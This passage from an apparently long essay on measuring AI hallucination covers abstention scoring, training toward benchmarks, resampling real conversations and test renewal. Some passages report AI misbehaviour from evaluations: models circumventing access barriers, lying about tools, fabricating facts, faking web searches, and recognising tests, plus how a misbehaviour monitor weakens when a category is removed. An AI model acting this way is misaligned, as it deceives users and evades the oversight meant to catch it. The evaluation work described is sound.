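A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so a guess improves the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate reported alongside the score is $i/(p+i+a)$.

At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%. It answered 16% of the questions correctly, so it got about 22% wrong and either abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 62%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81%, with 39% correct and about 49% wrong. Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many correct ones.

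Which of the two is more useful depends on what happens after the model abstains. The paper suggests that models like Haiku suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool. Someone with no other source may prefer GPT-5, which gives more correct answers, if they can check its answers.

Haiku's index score works out at about −6 and GPT-5's at about −10. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, enough to have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. The paper acknowledges this limitation but notes that no tested model came close to abstaining completely. Even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Abstaining from every question would also now leave a model further from the top, since the leading model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page scores 54.

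The hallucination rate alone can still hide how little a model answers, because a model that never answers has a rate of 0%. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. That rate means the model abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. It would have the same rate whether it had answered everything it knew or almost nothing.

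Reporting accuracy and hallucination separately helps, but any formula that combines them has to assign some value to abstention. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability now gives up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for not hallucinating. A model that always abstained would get 5 of these 15 points. With its results from the launch, GPT-5 would get about 4.9, despite answering 39% of the questions correctly.

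A tester can catch a model both answering when it should decline and declining when it should answer by including both kinds of question, as Ravichander and colleagues do in *HALoGEN*. Larger models in their tests weren't necessarily better at declining, so a tester can't infer how well a model declines from how well it answers, or vice versa.

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, focuses on models that answer when they should decline. It draws on 20 datasets, including questions that have no known answer, leave out a necessary detail or rest on false premises. It found that abstention dropped by an average of 24% in reasoning models. But a model that declined everything would handle every unanswerable question correctly, so a good result on those questions means little unless we also check that the model still answers ordinary ones.

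### Training toward the test

Developers who find a weak category usually train the model to do better there, which is much of the reason for having a targeted benchmark. This training can work well, as Zeng and colleagues found when they trained a model on problems aimed at its mathematical weaknesses.

A model may learn to do well on the test without overcoming the weakness being tested. It might learn to decline short, exam-like questions about obscure facts but still guess when the same facts come up in the middle of a long conversation. The instructions in AA-Omniscience create a similar risk. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt includes a warning against wrong answers, and most users never write such a warning.

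One common check is to compare scores on published questions with scores on private ones. Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original questions to help developers build more reliable models. It then dropped all 600 from version 1.1 and released a new public set. Across 86 models, it found a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores, and the average public score was 0.2 points lower.

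The comparison mainly shows that the two sets of questions are about equally hard. It doesn't show that developers avoid training on benchmark questions, because it dates from the launch of version 1.1, when the new public questions had presumably never been released before and the models had no chance to train on them. If future models do better on the public set than on the other set, that will be a sign of training on the public questions.

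Even then, comparing public and private scores won't detect training toward the benchmark's categories. The private questions test the same kind of knowledge in the same format, so a developer who trained a model on thousands of similar questions would raise both scores. To learn whether the model improved beyond those categories, a tester needs questions that differ in topic or form from the ones used in training.

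OpenAI did something close to this for other kinds of behavior. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built a test of how models react to barriers, such as a message denying access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Training on the test can't explain this difference, though OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar situations.

OpenAI gives no such assurance about the flagged conversations or the two tests for false reports. Astra's gains on them could come from better general behavior, practice on similar material or both. For its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A developer could similarly protect a hallucination test by keeping a few categories out of training.

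### Conflicting results for GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model's results on the flagged conversations suggested that it hallucinated less than GPT-5.4, but The Decoder's article *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* described hallucination as its weak spot because of its results on AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on the benchmark, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were 36% and 50%. Combining these rates with the index scores that Artificial Analysis published around the same time gives the approximate share of each kind of answer:

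| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini but gave far more wrong answers, because it almost never abstained, even though the instructions stated that abstaining was better than being wrong. The criticism is therefore fair, but the 86% figure exaggerates the gap a user would see. Excluding abstentions and partial answers, 39% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, compared with about 30% for each of the other two models.

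These results are consistent with OpenAI's. The critics compared GPT-5.5 with models from Anthropic and Google, while OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the index, mostly because it answered more questions correctly, and that its hallucination rate was modestly lower. GPT-5.4's index score was therefore about 6. If its hallucination rate was between 86% and 100%, it must have answered between 43% and 47% of the questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. The results of both tests suggest that GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5.4.

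A comparison with GPT-5.4 can't show that rival models abstain much more readily, because GPT-5.4 also seldom abstained. A company that compared each new model only with its predecessor could reduce errors with every release and still trail its competitors on admitting ignorance.

AA-Omniscience tests models without web search, which GPT-5.5 has in ChatGPT. Many of the benchmark's questions ask for a name, number or date that a search could find, so the model's hallucination rate in ChatGPT is probably much lower than 86%. The 86% figure matters more to a business that uses the model without search.

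But search helps only if the model uses it. *AA-Omniscience* argues that models which misjudge their own knowledge may not use a tool when they need one, or may use one needlessly. If GPT-5.5 is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones, it may not check the wrong ones. The benchmark doesn't let models search, so it supports neither the defense nor this reply. Search also doesn't help with every kind of query. In *HALLUHARD*, it didn't reduce an earlier GPT model's hallucinations about law.

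The grading may also favor some models over others. None of the four grades is for uncertain answers, so "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" could count as an ordinary error even though it warns the user. A reply that asks for more context counts as an abstention, so a model that often asks clarifying questions would get a lower hallucination rate, even if it invented an answer once the user replied. These rules could account for some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude, but the published figures don't show how much.

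OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, by having it write new final answers to real conversations. This test comes closest to measuring what users encounter, and its results were less favorable. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that they suggest an increase in fabricated facts compared with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI suspects that some of these fabrications are false alarms caused by de-identification, the removal of details that could identify users. It doesn't explain how, but de-identification might, for example, remove a company's name from a conversation about it. If the model then made up a plausible name, a grader could mark that as a fabrication, although the model would have had the name in the real conversation. GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response than GPT-5.4, so it might fill in missing details more often. The extra claims could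 also produce a real increase if OpenAI counted the share of answers with at least one fabricated fact.

OpenAI's method has another source of error. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer the conversations again, the rates of deceptive behavior differed from those in the model's original answers. If that difference is as large as the apparent increase in fabricated facts, the increase may be an artifact of the method. OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart and said it would investigate the category further. It isn't clear from this evidence whether GPT-5.5 invents facts more or less often than GPT-5.4 in ordinary conversations.

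## Measuring what the targeted score leaves out

A developer can keep its targeted set and still catch a rise in everyday errors, as long as it also grades other answers. Suppose it can afford to grade 3,000 answers from each new model. It might divide them like this:

| Part of the test | Answers | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 1,500 | Changes in the natural rate, including small rises in large categories |
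| Targeted set | 1,000 | Changes in the known weak categories |
| Extra queries for rare categories | 200 | New failures in categories that used to be safe |
| Fresh random sample that people read | 300 | Kinds of failure that nobody has listed |

The representative sample takes half the budget because small changes in the natural rate are hard to detect. Model B, the replacement chatbot that did better on the targeted test, had a natural rate of 8.6% against model A's 6.6%. With 1,500 representative queries for each model, a standard significance test would detect that difference only a little over half the time. If the tester drew the targeted queries at random within each category, those queries can also be used to estimate the category rates. Weighting those rates by each category's share of traffic then raises the chance of detection to about 80%. Queries that someone generated, or kept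 because a model failed on them, can't be used in this calculation.

### Errors on ordinary prompts

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company ran its models with web browsing on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI's chart gives these results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
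|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.8% leaves out answers whose only errors were minor. The other two columns imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 0.34 false claims per answer, so as many as a third of its answers could have contained some error. The grader's verdicts are also uncertain. People who checked them agreed with 75%, though OpenAI looked at the disagreements and thought the grader tended to catch errors the people missed. I trust the gap between the models more than the rates.

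A benchmark can also make a model look better than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI found errors in only about 1% of the claims gpt-5-thinking made with browsing on LongFact and FActScore, two similar public benchmarks. The grading method was different, so the comparison with 4.5% is rough.

The results for GPT-5.2 show why a tester needs both targeted and representative tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that monitors found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic from a pre-release trial with real users, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations and lying about tools. But when OpenAI removed the image from questions about an image and demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Few users leave out the image and also demand an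 integer, so a representative sample could easily miss this weakness. The missing-image test alone would not have shown that deception in real traffic had fallen.

The same document repeats the factual test on representative prompts and reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking performs on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. With browsing, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five domains, including law, finance and news. The overall rates appear only in charts, but Aigazine puts the share of answers with a major error at 5.8%, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. A tester needs about 1,200 answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, compared with about 60 for the difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3.

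OpenAI's announcements in 2026 mostly give relative improvements. The hallucination section of its GPT-6 Astra system card covers only conversations that users flagged, so it doesn't show how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

### Resampling real conversations

Before release, a new model has few or no conversations of its own to sample. Resampling gets around this by using conversations with the old model:

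1. The tester picks user messages at random from recent conversations.
2. The tester keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next answer.
4. A grader labels the answer.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real answers, which shows how good the forecast was.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviors before looking at the real ones. Here are four of them, per 100,000 answers:

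| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast accurately predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, but its rate for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, the forecast implied that fabrication would halve, but it rose by a fifth. "Fabricating facts" is also much narrower than hallucination. It covers only cases where the model's written reasoning indicates that what it tells the user is untrue, so it excludes every falsehood the model did not detect.

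To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations. The conversations then matched real use, but the largest errors remained, so the artificial setting caused most of the error. The software that generated the answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, which Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed, and tools may not have behaved as they did for real users. They estimate that without errors from the setting, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

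A tester can try to reduce the bias by resampling the old model too. If the new model's resampled rate is 20% higher than the old one's, the tester estimates the new model's real rate by raising the old model's real rate by 20%. Williams and colleagues publish the figures needed to check this correction for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. On those, it would have cut the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

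Even with these errors, resampling did better than a test built from past failures. OpenAI has sets of prompts on which earlier models produced disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, resampling predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and these prompts did so 7 times. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they had caught no failures by any model and so couldn't show a change. These results are for disallowed content, not hallucination, but a test made of flagged conversations is also built from past failures. Resampling's advantage was mainly in large changes. Over all 20 behaviors, it did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

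Models are also less likely to recognize resampled conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.1% of the resampled ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can resample public chats. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. They are useful for a rough idea of which failures are common, but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

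### A minimum for every category

Targeting gives few queries to categories that look safe, and Neyman allocation can do the same after an unlucky pilot. A minimum number of queries prevents this. To choose it, the tester should ask how much a clean result would prove. If a category's true hallucination rate is $h$, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in $n$ answers is

$$(1-h)^n$$

With a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers is 4.9%. So a tester who finds no hallucinations in 300 answers can't rule out a rate near 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers:

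| Answers with no hallucinations | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The minimum can be lower for categories with little traffic. In a category with 1% of traffic, even a rate of 9.5% adds only about 0.1 points to the natural rate, so 30 answers are enough. To get the same assurance for a category with 80% of traffic, the tester would need about 2,400 clean answers. A category where errors are dangerous, such as drug doses, may need 300 answers even if people rarely ask about it.

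This protection takes fairly few extra queries. A category with 1% of traffic already has about 15 queries in a representative sample of 1,500. Adding 20 more would bring it past 30, so the 200 extra answers in the budget can cover ten such categories.

### Looking for failures that nobody listed

A program that has to assign every query to a listed category will hide the queries that fit none of them. It therefore needs an "other" category, and people need to read the queries assigned to it. FactBench discarded the prompts that fitted no cluster, where an unlisted weakness would be easiest to miss.

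A tester can check whether the "other" category works by deleting a known category from the list. OpenAI ran this test for GPT-5.5 on the monitor that flags misbehavior by its coding agents. The monitor grades severity from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4. When OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, so many fell below the grades that reviewers mainly read. A hallucination tester could delete "requests for citations" from the list, then check whether those queries land in "other" and whether the people reading them notice the invented references.

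The fresh random sample guards against an out-of-date list, so it should be new for each release, while the representative sample can stay the same for several. If a category makes up 1% of traffic, the earlier formula gives about a 5% chance that a random sample of 300 queries will miss it altogether.

A sample is more likely to include a category than to reveal that the model often hallucinates on it. If the model hallucinates on 40% of queries in the category, there is a 30% chance that the sample contains no hallucinated answer from it and a 66% chance that it contains at most one. A reader could easily dismiss a single hallucinated answer as a fluke. The tester should therefore keep the old samples and read them together with the new ones. After four releases, the combined samples would contain about 12 queries from the category and about 5 hallucinated answers.

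A large developer can find much rarer problems. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any new kind of misbehavior with at least ten examples. With about 700,000 conversations, it should catch any that occurs in more than about 0.003% of answers. By the same rule, a sample of 300 would reveal only problems that occur in more than about 7% of answers, though a careful reader may need fewer than ten examples.

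In Williams and colleagues' data, the search would have found the fake web searches before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which they first appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this is one fairly common behavior, so it is limited evidence that the search would find others.

### Showing whether the ranking depends on the weights

Besides the category rates and weights, a published score should come with each category's abstention rate and number of queries. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, come fairly close to this. Their suite, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, has four tests with separate scores:

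- **Grounding** tests whether a long answer sticks to a supplied document.
- **Multimodal** asks questions about images.
- **Parametric** asks for facts from memory.
- **Search** asks questions that usually need several web searches.

The main score is the plain average of the four accuracy scores. The table shows that average for five of the 15 models, then recalculates it with different weights:

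| Model | Equal weights | Search 40%, others 20% each | Grounding 70%, others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 62.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 55.7 | 57.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro stays in first place unless Grounding gets about two thirds of the weight. Second place is less secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro holds it with Search at 25% of the weight, but GPT-5 overtakes it once Search counts for more than about 26%. The average would be a poor guide for a company that wants a model to summarize its documents, because it ranks o3 above Claude 4.5 Opus even though o3 scored 36.2 on Grounding and Opus scored 62.1.

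Separate scores can also reveal a problem in one part of the test. Cheng and colleagues removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and used Gemini models to filter some of the questions in other ways. Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third from last, although Pro was first or second on the other three tests. These models may simply be worse at searching, but failure selection would produce the same result. For Parametric, the team avoided the problem by filtering with open-weight models that aren't on the leaderboard.

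The main score treats an abstention on a factual question as no better than a wrong answer, so it hides that GPT-5 mini gives far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, a difference SimpleQA also showed. On Parametric, GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.4%), but the published abstention rates imply that it got about 16% of the questions wrong, compared with about 69% for o4-mini.

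### Renewing the test

Traffic shares need updating more often than the categories do. In Williams and colleagues' data, a typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of the weekly variation, but it suggests that a developer should weight by recent traffic.

New categories are worth adding when the "other" category grows or its hallucination rate rises well above the natural rate. The tester should also redraw the categories when the product gains a tool, since web search changed which domain was worst for Claude Opus 4.5. If a targeted category's hallucination rate falls to that of everyday questions, the tester can cut most of its queries but should keep the minimum in case the problem returns.

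Each renewal makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. In August 2025, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's December chart showed rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model. Different prompts, settings or grading are a more likely explanation for the change than a later version of the model. Comparing GPT-5.2's 5.8% with the 4.8% from August would suggest that OpenAI's models had become less accurate, but GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in the December comparison. OpenAI warns in Astra's card that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its graders and datasets change.

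If the old model is still available, the tester can run it on the new test. Once its developer has withdrawn it, the only fair comparison is on a frozen core, a set of queries that stays the same along with its grader and weights. A core of 500 representative queries can show large changes over several releases, but it would miss a fall from 8.8% to 5.8% about half the time.

The tester should save every model's answers to the core as well as the scores. When Cheng and colleagues updated Grounding, they kept the prompts but replaced the judge models that grade the answers. After a change like this, a tester who has saved the old answers can grade them with the new judges, which separates the effect of changing the judges from changes in the models being tested.

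A frozen core works only for questions whose answers stay correct. For Search, three people checked that each answer was unlikely to change within five years. Questions about current events belong in the part of the test that the tester renews.

The core will also become less useful over time, either because its questions leak into training data or because models stop failing on them. Before retiring it, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same models so that readers can see how the two scales relate. When OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content had become too easy, its GPT-5 card reported results from both that test and the harder set that was to replace it.
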